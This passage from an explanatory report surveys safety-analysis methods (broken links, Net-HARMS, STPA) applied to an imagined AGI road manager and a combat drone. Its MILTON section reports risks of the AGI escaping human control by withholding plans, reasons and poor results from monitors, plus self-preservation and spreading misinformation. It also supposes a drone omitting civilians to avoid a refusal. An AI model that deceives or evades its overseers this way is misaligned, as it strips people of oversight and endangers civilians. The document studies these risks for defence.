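The team held three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which jobs now done in road transport an AGI could take over. In the second and third, they built an abstraction hierarchy, starting with MILTON's goals of safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. They then discussed what such a system would consist of, including its people, technology and infrastructure. They also considered the requirements for privacy, human rights and fairness, and whether the public would trust the system. During this work they noted consequences that designers might or might not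 anticipate, and later used these notes to look for risks.

They started from a model of how Australia's road system is currently controlled, which focused on the introduction of new technology. They also drew on their long experience of road safety research.

The result was MILTON, a government-owned system that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. It controls autonomous vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, while a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. Some people still drive conventional cars. Six of the researchers then met for two days to turn this description into networks of tasks, agents and information. The research team analysed these networks with the broken links method, which models failures in the flow of information between elements, not failures of the elements themselves.

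Some of these choices could easily have been different. If a private company had owned MILTON, profit would have been one of its values, and falling short on profit or giving it too much weight would have raised questions that do not arise for a government department. An analyst modelling the world around a combat drone faces similar choices. A drone whose manufacturer can update its software during a war can fail in different ways from one whose software only the air force can change.

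### Do the results just repeat the assumptions?

The main objection to these methods is that the results reflect the analysts' own assumptions. Analysts invent the system, decide how its parts connect, imagine each failure and judge the consequences. If they already believe that AGI is dangerous, they will probably model it as dangerous.

MILTON offers some support for this. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* cites earlier work that had listed an AGI removing itself from human control as a speculated danger, and the team used some of that work to build its networks. The team then identified ways MILTON might do this, so the result gives readers who doubted the danger little reason to change their minds.

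The public relations risks are a better test, because the team reports that earlier research on AGI risk had not identified them. If MILTON gives the public too little information about how well it is meeting its goals, people may come to distrust it, and the authorities may even remove it. But the team had included managing public relations from the start, as one of MILTON's five main tasks. The analysis added the consequences, particularly how failures elsewhere could damage public acceptance.

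Analysts can benefit from working out the consequences of their own assumptions. Engineers supply everything in a fault tree, for example, but can still be surprised by how much a shared cause raises the total probability of failure. The objection is more serious for broken nodes, because the analyst's judgement supplies the consequences as well as the starting point. On MILTON, members of the same team built the world, worked through the failures and reviewed the results. Reviewing one another's work can catch slips, but is much less likely to expose a belief they all share.

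One remedy is to ask people who did not invent the imagined future to put themselves in it. Dekker and Woods did this in 1999, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, for a proposed form of air traffic control called free flight. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would step in only for exceptional problems. Since no such system existed, the researchers invited four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to a laboratory, gave them faked pages from future handbooks, and showed them still pictures of a future radar screen.

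They then introduced an incident in which two streams of traffic were crossing and one aircraft lost its radio, just after reporting that it had started to climb. Its altitude reports had also become unreliable. One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but the others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". The group considered taking over only the nearest few, but thought that mixing controlled and uncontrolled aircraft might make matters worse. A general warning seemed of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers agreed on none of these options, and one eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

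Dekker and Woods concluded that the role itself was a trap, because controllers would at first lack the evidence to justify stepping in, and by the time they had it they might be too late to help. This contradicted the assumption behind free flight, that people could wait for an exception and then deal with it. The experiment was small, and it used still pictures with no time limit, so it could not measure how well controllers would perform under pressure. It is nonetheless good evidence that an envisioned world can produce results its designers did not expect.

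The researchers argued that such a study is valid to the extent that its problems represent the real weak points of the future system and its participants have real expertise. For the radar mission, analysts could meet the first condition by writing a handbook for an imaginary drone, giving it to pilots who have directed today's test aircraft, and having someone play a drone that argues for a doubtful strike while the data link is failing. The second condition is harder to meet because nobody has supervised an AGI. Today's pilots could show how a newcomer might respond, but someone with ten years in the job might respond quite differently.

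### The date of the future

Another way to test an assumption is to change it and see which findings still hold. The arrival date of AGI is a good assumption to test this way. The MILTON team chose 2050 to fit estimates of between 2040 and 2070, for which it cited publications from 2011 and 2016. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a page from Salmon's university, calls arrival by 2050 "the consensus". There is no such consensus now, as forecasts made in late 2026 differ widely and many give much earlier dates.

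Setting the scenario earlier would considerably change the conditions in which MILTON operates. The team assumed that conventional cars would still share the roads with autonomous ones in 2050. In the early 2030s, conventional cars would probably make up most of the traffic, so MILTON would have to influence drivers through signs, apps and the radio instead of controlling many vehicles directly, as the team had imagined.

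If AGI arrives early, it could come to combat drones as a software upgrade to an aircraft like the Fury. The cockpit display, the training and the rules of engagement would all date from a time when drones carried out directives without arguing. By 2050, an air force might have designed all of these around AGI. Findings about the display or the supervisor's experience therefore depend heavily on when AGI arrives. The finding about values depends on it much less, because a drone that gives no weight to the rules of engagement would be dangerous in either case.

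The date also affects which safeguards analysts can take for granted. A specialist team monitors MILTON, and analysts can reasonably assume that such a team would exist and be competent in 2050. If they move the same system to 2030, they have to ask who would train the team and whether it would be ready in time.

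## Failures in the flow of information between people and machines

An abstraction hierarchy shows what a system needs to work, but not what information passes between which people and machines. Human factors analysts model this with Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which represents a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (2017), Stanton and Harvey adapted EAST to look for risks by cutting the links in these networks, a procedure known as broken links. They assumed that nearly all accidents happen at least partly because information fails to get through. One of their examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour without anyone on the bridge knowing that its bow doors were open.

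### Three networks of the same system

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. For the radar mission, the three EAST networks might contain the following:

| Network | Nodes | Example of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the site; identify it; request permission; decide; strike or abort | The decision depends on the request |
| Social | Drone, supervisor, commander, intelligence staff, maintainers, friendly aircraft | The drone sends messages to the supervisor |
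| Information | Position, image, identification, people near the site, rules of engagement, permission | The identification is based on the image |

The agents in a social network can be people, machines or organisations. Analysts link two agents if information passes between them. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, a study of the imagined traffic manager MILTON, linked two tasks if one followed or depended on the other, if they happened together, or if the outcome of one influenced the other.

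Analysts then combine the networks by listing which items from the information network should travel along each link between agents and each link between tasks. In the radar mission, the link from the drone to the supervisor should carry the position, the image, the identification and any sighting of people near the site.

*Using EAST to Inform Systems Architecture Design* (Steane, Hart and colleagues, 2023) used the networks to explore what drones would change in mountain rescue. The researchers interviewed five members of British rescue teams about an imaginary search for a missing person, both as they would run it now and as they might run it with more advanced drones. A drone added new agents, much more information, and new tasks such as checking batteries and waiting 20 to 30 minutes for permission to fly. Software that classifies images could help rescuers handle the information, but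 the researchers warned that rescuers might treat it as another crew member and rely on it too much. Five interviews are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they were enough to identify tasks that a designer thinking only about the aircraft could easily miss.

Network density is the number of links divided by the number of possible links. If direction matters, each of *n* nodes could have a link to *n* − 1 others, so:

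density = number of links ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

*Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) reports that the nine agents in a submarine crew returning to periscope depth had 29 of the 72 possible links, a density of 0.4. That total counts each direction between two agents as a separate link. If direction doesn't matter, there are only 36 possible links.

High density gives information more routes around a failed link, but it can also mean more messages for people to deal with. Density also gives every link equal weight, so in the radar mission, a link from the maintainers to the commander would count as much as the one that carries the drone's request to strike.

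### Distributed situation awareness

Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. Psychologists have often studied it in individuals, but EAST is based on the theory of distributed situation awareness, which treats it as a property of the whole system. Each agent has its own partial view, and agents exchange information to keep their views compatible, though not necessarily identical. For example, the supervisor doesn't need to know the drone's engine temperature unless it affects whether the drone can finish the mission.

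Stanton counts machines among the agents that hold awareness. In the analysis, a drone has awareness if it holds information that somebody else may need, which needn't imply that it is conscious.

Under this theory, an analyst investigating a bad strike looks for the exchange of information that should have taken place. Suppose the drone's camera had detected people beside the radar, and the supervisor knew that the rules forbid a strike with civilians present. Between them, they had all the information needed to call off the strike. Asking whether the supervisor "lost" situation awareness would be misleading, because the supervisor never knew about the people. Stanton adds that one agent can sometimes make up for another's poor awareness, as a suspicious supervisor might by asking for a second image.

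### Breaking one link

The broken links method (EAST-BL) works as follows:

1. Build the three networks and combine them.
2. Choose a link in the social network, in one direction.
3. Take one item of information that should pass along it, and assume that it doesn't arrive.
4. Write down what could follow. This is a risk.
5. Propose a safeguard.
6. Repeat for every item on every link, then do the same for the task network.

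Analysts leave the links in the information network intact. Stanton and Harvey reason that information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it.

In the radar mission, the drone's camera picks up three civilians walking out of a building next to the radar as the drone approaches the site. The analyst breaks the link from drone to supervisor for this information only, so the supervisor still receives the position, an image from before the civilians came out, and a correct identification of the radar. Nothing in the request conflicts with the commander's rules, so the supervisor approves it, and the strike kills the civilians.

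The analyst can also trace the later effects of the missing information. The supervisor reports a successful strike to the commander, who sees no reason to change the rules before the next drone goes out.

Breaking the same link for other items produces other risks:

| Item that doesn't arrive | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Position | The supervisor can't check the site against a list of protected places |
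| Image | The supervisor refuses a lawful strike, or approves one without seeing the target |
| Confidence in the identification | The supervisor treats a guess as a firm identification |

The procedure doesn't require the analyst to explain why the drone failed to report civilians near the target. The display might have no symbol for people, the software might send images only once a minute, or the radio might drop part of the message. An AGI might leave the civilians out because mentioning them would probably lead to a refusal. These causes require different safeguards, so an analyst who stops at "the drone must report people near the target" has only restated the problem. Many of the safeguards in the published extracts from Stanton and Harvey's analysis do the same. For example, their remedy for the risk that a pilot's superior doesn't hear about near misses is that pilots must clearly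 report them.

Analysts can also break only the links they have drawn, so breaking links won't reveal a missing one. If the radar mission's network has no link from the supervisor back to the intelligence staff, for example, nobody will tell the staff when a target description proves wrong. This could be a serious flaw, and to find it an analyst has to look at the network and ask which links ought to be there.

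### Hawk jets that imitate missiles

Stanton and Harvey tried the method on a real Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets imitated missiles skimming the sea so that ships' crews could practise detecting them. The Hawk had no radar altimeter, the instrument that accurately measures height above the water, and pilots judged their height by eye from the waves. After a Hawk hit the sea in 2000, without loss of life, the Navy raised the minimum height. It raised it again in 2012, after less experienced pilots had joined the programme.

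The researchers built the networks from interviews with one expert, supplemented by official documents, and the expert commented on drafts. The densities below follow from the formula above, with direction ignored for information:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 7 | 19 | 0.45 |
| Task | 10 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Information | 25 | 50 | 0.17 |

The pilot exchanged information with every other agent, which made the pilot the most prominent node. The sea also counted as an agent because pilots got information about their height from it, although it received none.

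The researchers found 137 risks by breaking the 19 social links and 12 task links. Several concerned the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. For instance, if pilots don't report near misses, the duty holder can't take them into account when deciding how low a Hawk may fly. The expert said that pilots did vary in what they reported, because they had different ideas of what counted as a near miss. This is only anecdotal evidence that the method had identified a real weakness.

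The study's best-known result is that risk can move from one part of a system to another. Flying higher made the exercise safer for Hawk pilots but made the imitation missile less realistic, so the frigate's crew would be less prepared for a real one. Stanton illustrates the danger with HMS *Sheffield*, a British warship hit by a missile in 1982. The crew detected it too late to react, and 20 of them died.

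Stanton and Harvey present this shift as a discovery of the analysis, although the description of the exercise they drew up before building the networks already lists poorer training as a possible result of flying higher. The networks help whoever sets the minimum height by putting the pilots' safety and the crew's training in one model, but the case doesn't show that breaking links would have revealed a trade-off nobody had noticed.

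The total of 137 also depends on how finely the analysts divided the information. When they broke the link between issuing the risk document and revising the safe height, they recorded six risks. Five of these are nearly identical: in each, some part of the assessment (the document itself, the likelihood, the severity and so on) fails to prompt a revision. Analysts who treated the assessment as one item would have recorded far fewer risks without missing much.

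Researchers have also analysed the Hawk exercise with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which concentrates on commands.

### What broken links found in MILTON

The MILTON team applied the same method to its imagined system. It divided the management of a state's roads into five main tasks with 37 subtasks. The main tasks had 15 of 20 possible links between them, a density of 0.75. The social network had 33 agents, including MILTON, the police, cyclists, phone apps and social media. The information network had 41 items. One analyst broke the links, a second checked the results, and the rest of the team reviewed them.

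They found 141 risks from broken task links and 222 from broken social links, 363 in all:

| Kind of risk | Task links | Social links |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 |
| Design | None listed | 26 |
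| **All risks** | **141** | **222** |

The columns add up to more than their totals because one risk can be of several kinds. If MILTON loses track of a connected vehicle, for example, it can't manage that vehicle safely or efficiently.

Most of the risks are mundane, and an ordinary traffic computer could fail in similar ways. For example, without crash data, MILTON can't learn what makes a road dangerous, and without traffic reports, the driver of a partly automated car may choose a bad route.

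The 21 risks of escape from human control make up about 6% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how likely an escape is. In these risks, MILTON fails to tell the people monitoring it about its plans, behaviour, reasons or the courses of action it has simulated. It might also withhold figures that reflect badly on it, such as rising deaths or emissions, and so avoid losing some of its autonomy. The team concluded that human controllers need to know what an AGI is aware of, as well as what is happening on the roads. For a combat drone, that could mean showing the supervisor which other plans the drone considered and why it rejected them.

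These 21 risks don't depend on any theory of the AGI's motives, because the controllers are equally uninformed whether MILTON hides a plan or a software fault deletes it. That is an advantage when nobody knows what an AGI's motives would be. But analysts using this method break one link at a time, and a deliberate attempt to escape would probably break several together. MILTON might withhold its plan, its reasons and its poor results all in a week when the monitoring team was short of staff. Stanton and Harvey suggested studying simultaneous failures in future work. Such studies seem essential for an AGI, because withholding everything together would remove the discrepancies that give controllers a chance to notice a single failure.

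The team also examined how missing information affects learning, coding each risk by whether it would hinder improvements to MILTON, to the road system, or to both. For task links the counts are 56, 23 and 62, which add up to all 141 risks. For social links they are 12, 163 and 46, or 221 of 222. Since 362 of the 363 risks would hinder improvement, that category can't help designers decide which risks matter most. The result also follows almost automatically from the method, since any agent deprived of information has less to learn from.

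### An inconsistency in the social network

The MILTON team states that its social network included only links between MILTON and other agents. With 33 agents, there can be at most 64 such links, one in each direction between MILTON and each of the other 32 agents. But the team reports 546 links and a density of 0.51.

The reported figures are consistent with a much denser network. If any agent can send information to any other, 33 agents have 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible links. A network with 546 of these links has a density of about 0.52, while one with 64 would have a density of only 0.06.

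Other results also suggest that the network included more than MILTON's own links. The team names phone apps, the police and social media as the key agents. It gives apps and social media high scores for betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. If the network held only MILTON's own links, every path between two other agents would run through MILTON, and every agent except MILTON would score zero. The team also says that MILTON probably couldn't contact cyclists and pedestrians directly and would have to reach them through apps and the media, which requires links between those channels and their users.

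The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the network measures on a full network but broke only MILTON's links. The number of risks supports this. Breaking 546 links should produce at least 546 risks if each link carries something worth sending, but the team found 222. If they broke 64 links or fewer, they found about 3.5 or more risks per link, which is close to the 4.4 per link in the Hawk study.

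If so, the 222 risks remain valid as a list of what might go wrong between MILTON and its immediate contacts. The team's remarks about the density of the system's connections are less well supported. The team compares the density of 0.51 with values of 0.20 to 0.26 from a study of illegal online markets, but readers can't tell which links the higher figure includes.

Breaking only the drone's own links is a restriction that matters more for a combat drone, because the analyst would miss cases where the commander changes the rules of engagement and the supervisor doesn't hear about it. The MILTON team acknowledges that it missed some emergent risks by leaving out links between other agents.

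### Net-HARMS and pairs of failures

Dallat, Salmon and Goode (2018) designed the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) to find emergent risks directly. Analysts first divide an activity into tasks, including planning and management. They then identify task risks by checking each task against a standard list of failures, such as happening too late, not happening, or being poorly communicated. Finally, they link related tasks in a network and identify emergent risks by asking how the failure of one task could make another fail.

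In *Injury in the Wild*, Dallat and Salmon (2017) use a five-day rafting and camping trip for students as their test case. In one chain of failures they describe, the organisers write a poor outline of the programme, so the rafting starts at the wrong time and finishes in the dark, and wet students become hypothermic as the temperature drops. Someone assessing only the rafting would probably think about rapids and life jackets rather than the programme outline.

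Suppose that in the radar mission the intelligence staff deliver new target descriptions late. The maintainers are left short of time for the linked task, loading the descriptions onto the drone, and skip the final check. The drone takes off with a mixture of old and new descriptions and matches a civilian weather radar to a military entry. Late delivery alone might only have delayed the flight, and skipping the check might have done no harm if the file had been complete.

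The number of combinations grows quickly. If ten tasks can each fail in five ways, there are 50 task risks. If each task also affects three others that can each fail in five ways, the analyst has 10 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 750 pairs of failures to consider. For the rafting trip, the researchers identified 232 task risks and 1,363 emergent ones. Of the emergent risks, 1,131 came from design, planning and review rather than the trip itself.

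Dallat and colleagues compared their predictions with real accident data and found that they had anticipated almost all the risks in it. Hutchinson's summary of the study, *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, reports that they predicted all but 4 of 119 contributing factors. The method also predicted 1,476 risks that didn't appear in the data, which makes the high hit rate less impressive. Some of these extra risks may be real ones that hadn't yet injured anyone, or that staff hadn't known to report, but an organiser would still have to decide which of them deserved attention. A later study by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individual users did poorly and that pooling their analyses helped considerably.

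"Emergent" has a fairly narrow meaning here, because every Net-HARMS chain begins with a task that somebody does badly, late or not at all. The misunderstanding over the word "confirmed" in the radar mission didn't begin with such a failure. An analyst using Net-HARMS might still find it, but only by classing the software's labelling or the supervisor's training as a failure.

### False and misused information

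Broken links analysis identifies only risks from missing information, because it works by removing information. The 363 risks in the MILTON study therefore can't show that missing information is more dangerous than false information. If the analysts had made each message false instead, they would have identified many risks from false information.

A false report can be more dangerous than a missing one. If the drone sends no report about people near the radar, an experienced supervisor may notice the gap and ask, but a false report that the site is clear gives the supervisor no reason to ask. A safeguard against missing reports, such as refusing any request with an empty field, would not catch a false one.

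People can also receive information without benefiting from it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026) discusses accidents involving two warships, the USS *Fitzgerald* and the *Helge Ingstad*. Both crews had sufficient data on their radars and displays but never turned it into a shared understanding they could act on. It is not obvious that another message would have helped them.

One defence is to define a failure to communicate very broadly. Stanton and Harvey describe the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which a driver passed a red signal, as a failure of the signals to communicate the state of the line to the driver. On this definition the method also covers misread information, but it is hard to think of a human mistake it would exclude. The broad definition also makes the right remedy less clear, because a signal that isn't lit needs a new bulb, while one that drivers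 see and misinterpret may need a different design or position.

Missing information often leads to false information. The MILTON team notes that an AGI with incomplete data may fill the gaps by inference and reach the wrong conclusion. A drone that hasn't received the latest target descriptions could likewise send its supervisor a confident but mistaken identification. An analyst can find such errors by tracing the effects of a broken link far enough.

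Breaking links doesn't help when no agent in the system has the correct information to begin with. If the drone mistakes a weather radar for a military one, there is no correct report for the analyst to remove. Similarly, the MILTON team's concern that an AGI might use social media to spread misinformation and turn the public against human drivers came from noticing how central social media was to the network and considering how MILTON could exploit that, not from breaking links.

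EAST networks can represent false information, at least in hindsight. Stanton used them to examine the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a car, then a bicycle. The car's automatic emergency braking was switched off, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. Stanton marked the failed nodes, including 8 of the 26 items of information. Investigators had already identified the software's errors, but an analyst working before the crash would have had to imagine them.

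Stanton lists "wrong" information among possible future developments of the broken links method. One simple extension would be to ask several questions about each item. For the civilians near the radar, the answers might be:

| What happens to the information | What could follow |
|---|---|
| The drone doesn't send it | The supervisor approves the strike, unless the gap prompts a question |
| The drone reports that nobody is there | The supervisor approves the strike with unjustified confidence |
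| It arrives after the missile has left | The supervisor can save the civilians only if the missile can still turn away |
| The supervisor receives it but takes the civilians for soldiers | The supervisor approves the strike under the wrong rule |

Asking all four questions about each entry would have increased the Hawk study's 137 entries to nearly 550 and MILTON's 363 to more than 1,400. Analysts with limited time could ask the questions only about items that a decision to use force depends on.

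## Commands that are wrong, late or missing

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) concentrates on commands, such as an order to abort, which a broken links analysis treats as one item of information among many. Analysts work out who or what commands whom, then ask when it would be dangerous to give each command or not to give it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the method from a theory of why accidents happen.

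### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that the theory, called the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations have to keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when they don't. They can fail because a part breaks, a command doesn't suit the situation, a report misleads whoever receives it, or nobody thought to set a limit.

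In one of their examples, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As instructed for a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a failed part would have found none. The design lacked a constraint (a condition it must always satisfy) that the software must never replace a dummy missile with a live one.

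STPA has four steps:

1. Choose the losses to prevent, and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out the causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to take effect.

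In the radar mission, the losses might be civilian deaths and the destruction of friendly aircraft. STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than conventional analysis, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One example is the drone attacking a site that the rules of engagement protect. An outdated target description is a possible cause of that hazard. Analysts leave causes for the fourth step because naming them too early makes it easy to overlook others.

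In the control structure, the commander sets rules for the supervisor, the supervisor approves or aborts the drone's attacks, and the drone steers itself and releases the missile. Images, positions and reports travel the other way. Each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. For example, the supervisor might believe that nobody is near the radar.

### Four ways to get an abort wrong

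A command can be unsafe because a controller doesn't give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. For the supervisor's order to abort, the analysis might run as follows:

| How the order is unsafe | Radar mission | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Civilians approach the radar and the supervisor doesn't abort | The display must show a current view of the site until release, or warn that the view is old |
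| Given when harmful | The missile is in flight, and diverting it would drop it on a village | Before release, the drone must find an empty area where a diverted missile can fall |
| Badly timed or ordered | A delayed approval arrives after the abort, and the drone resumes its attack | The drone must reject any approval sent before the latest abort |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to an order that the supervisor sends once | None |

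The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. Designers could make the abort one of these by turning it into a hold, which locks the weapon until the supervisor lifts it. The supervisor might then lift the hold while civilians were still close by, or forget to lift it, leaving the radar working when friendly aircraft arrived. One requirement would be that the drone must get fresh approval after a hold ends.

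The hardware timer from the fault tree example works the other way round, because it makes permission a command that the supervisor must keep sending. If jamming interrupts the signal, permission stops too soon and the weapon locks. This protects civilians, but it also lets the enemy protect the radar by jamming.

Analysts can turn an unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it. For example, "the supervisor does not abort when civilians are near the site" becomes "the supervisor must abort when civilians are near the site." The constraint alone gives a designer little guidance. The requirements in the table come from asking what the supervisor or the drone would need to comply.

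Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". Every unsafe command may well fit into one of them, but analysts can still miss situations in which a command is dangerous. The second row, for example, depends on an analyst having thought of the village.

Analysts also keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. In the fault tree, the timer lowered the hazard's probability and therefore its risk rating. STPA analysts assume the worst case, in which the timer might not work, so the missing abort still needs attention. They don't have to invent failure rates for people and software, but they also have no figure for deciding which problem to fix first.

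### From an unsafe command to its causes

In some causal scenarios, a controller gives the right command but it never takes effect, as with the jammed links and broken radios in the fault tree. Other scenarios explain why a controller would make a bad decision. A supervisor might fail to abort because the image is a minute old, because the procedures reserve that decision for the commander, or because an earlier abort seems to have worked and nothing on the display contradicts this.

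Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give an example in which an uncrewed aircraft's software and its remote operator act on conflicting information about the wind at the runway. The aircraft is low on fuel, but the software abandons the landing because it has detected a strong sideways slip at altitude and infers a crosswind at the runway, where it has no measurement. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land, so the operator doesn't send the command that would force a landing. The operator may then request another landing, which the software will abandon for the same reason while the fuel runs down.

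Bowers, a member of a US Air Force flight test squadron, also used STPA on a real aircraft. In July 2023 the squadron tested an XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone, flown by neural networks trained in simulation. Beforehand, the test team held three STPA sessions totalling 11 days, including training. The team treated the networks as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around them would be sufficient, without trying to predict what the networks would do.

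The analysis found three weaknesses:

- Limiters kept each of the networks' commands within a permitted range, but they couldn't block dangerous combinations of permitted commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing further and further from side to side.
- A mechanism switched the networks off if the aircraft exceeded limits on height or speed. The team couldn't easily change those limits, so it couldn't test the mechanism without pushing the aircraft to the real ones.
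- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the networks were doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when they weren't in control.

Inspecting each part separately could easily miss the last problem, because the mode indicator might work exactly as specified. The design was already fixed when the team found these weaknesses. The team could compensate for some of them by changing the test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call this heavy-handed and recommend using STPA during design. Their case is better evidence for early analysis than an invented example because it concerns a real aircraft, but they don't report what a different method would have found in the same 11 days.

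### The Hawk exercise as a control structure

In *Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP) applied to a Royal Navy...*, Stanton, Harvey and Allison (2019) applied STPA to the exercise in which Hawk jets imitate missiles, also the subject of Stanton and Harvey's broken links study. They drew on a workshop with nine specialists, two interviews with a senior wing commander, and official documents. A separate team of defence specialists then reviewed the findings.

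The researchers chose three hazards: the Hawk hitting the sea, the Hawk hitting the frigate, and the frigate's crew getting inadequate training for a real attack. The third hazard means that flying too high counts as unsafe, as well as flying too low.

The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, is at the top of the control structure and gives the duty holder procedures for assessing risks to life. The duty holder sets limits for the pilot, who flies the Hawk. The Hawk appears on the frigate's radar as an approaching missile, and the crew must classify the threat and respond. Reports of new risks and near misses go back up the structure. The sea is shown to one side, linked to both the pilot and the crew.

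The researchers listed 19 interactions between these seven parties and applied the four categories to each, identifying 88 unsafe control actions. In the example they emphasise most, the regulator fails to provide the procedures, perhaps because its knowledge of earlier accidents is incomplete. No equipment breaks, and they argue that the British military's traditional safety methods would not have covered this relationship.

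Many of their safety constraints add very little. For example, the process for assessing risk could be too vague, and the matching constraint is that it should not be. A more specific constraint is that the pilot must have an accurate height reading. A radar altimeter would provide one, but the researchers considered it unviable to spend about £1 million per jet on an aircraft that was leaving service. This constraint would have been much more useful to the people who originally chose the aircraft for the job.

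The entries on waves show how the diagram can affect the result. Pilots judge their height from the waves, so a flat sea is dangerous, and the analysis lists it among the 88. Stanton and colleagues state that they produced a constraint for every entry, but the appendix has only "N/A" for this one. They had recorded the waves as a control action from the sea to the pilot, and nobody can make the sea rougher. If they had recorded the waves as feedback that the pilot needs, they would probably have asked what should happen when that feedback is missing. One answer is that the duty holder should forbid low flying over calm water.

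The researchers warn that STPA takes a lot of time and relies on the knowledge of the people involved. Larger systems make this worse. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, examined plans for electric air taxis in British airspace and found 317 unsafe control actions. They took only the 110 highest-priority ones to the fourth step, which alone produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which exposed gaps in existing rules or procedures.

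The analysts chose the 110 by combining the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy and expert scores, including scores for likelihood. STPA had let them search for problems without estimating probabilities, but they needed rough estimates to decide what to work on.

### One pilot and several drones

In the F-22 tests, each pilot directed one drone. A pilot directing several drones, which might also pass tasks to each other, would share authority with them in ways that a simple chain of command doesn't describe.

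Robertson (2019), in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, used STPA to analyze a drone that the Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop as a fighter pilot's wingman. Robertson objected that earlier analyses of autonomous drones calculated how likely a component was to fail, which is different from preventing a hazard.

Standard STPA examines the commands of one controller at a time. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) argue that analysts need more guidance when several controllers work as a team. They define nine kinds of interaction, including sharing authority over the same task, handing it over, changing who is in charge, and joining or leaving the team. They classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions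 than systems already in use, though the researchers caution that their sample doesn't represent all systems.

They extend the third step of STPA to combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to check. For *n* controllers and *m* commands, the formula is:

combinations = 2^(*n* × *m*)

If a pilot and four drones can each start or call off an attack, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of commands given and not given, even ignoring the order in which they arrive. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps the number of combinations manageable and automates part of the search.

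Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed the approach into a full method, STPA-Teaming. It looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. If a pilot directs two drones against the radar site and a supervisor on the ground can also command them, these might look as follows:

| Problem with authority | What could happen |
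|---|---|
| Gap | Each drone leaves the other to watch for civilians, and neither does |
| Overlap | The supervisor approves the strike just as the pilot aborts it |
| Transfer | The pilot hands a drone to the supervisor as civilians appear, and each expects the other to abort |
| Mismatch | The pilot means to cancel the whole attack, but the software applies the abort to one drone and the other carries on |

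In the last case, the danger comes from the second drone, which never received an order to stop. An analyst who looked only at the pilot's order would miss this, because that order was correct and on time.

Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because a second analysis often finds something new whatever the method.

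### Components that learn

If a drone strikes a weather radar that its neural network misidentified, an analyst can trace the strike to that error. To explain the error, the analyst may have to look back months before the mission, to when engineers chose the training images.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to its summary table, only two of them modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues therefore propose DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the network. They demonstrated it on a car's automatic emergency braking.

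For the combat drone, analysts would treat the instruction to collect a certain kind of training image as a command, which they could examine like any other. If nobody gives that instruction for snow-covered weather radars, the network may never learn to recognise them. A possible requirement is that intelligence staff approve the list of conditions the images cover before training starts. This seems a clear improvement because it connects a failure in flight to a decision that someone can change.

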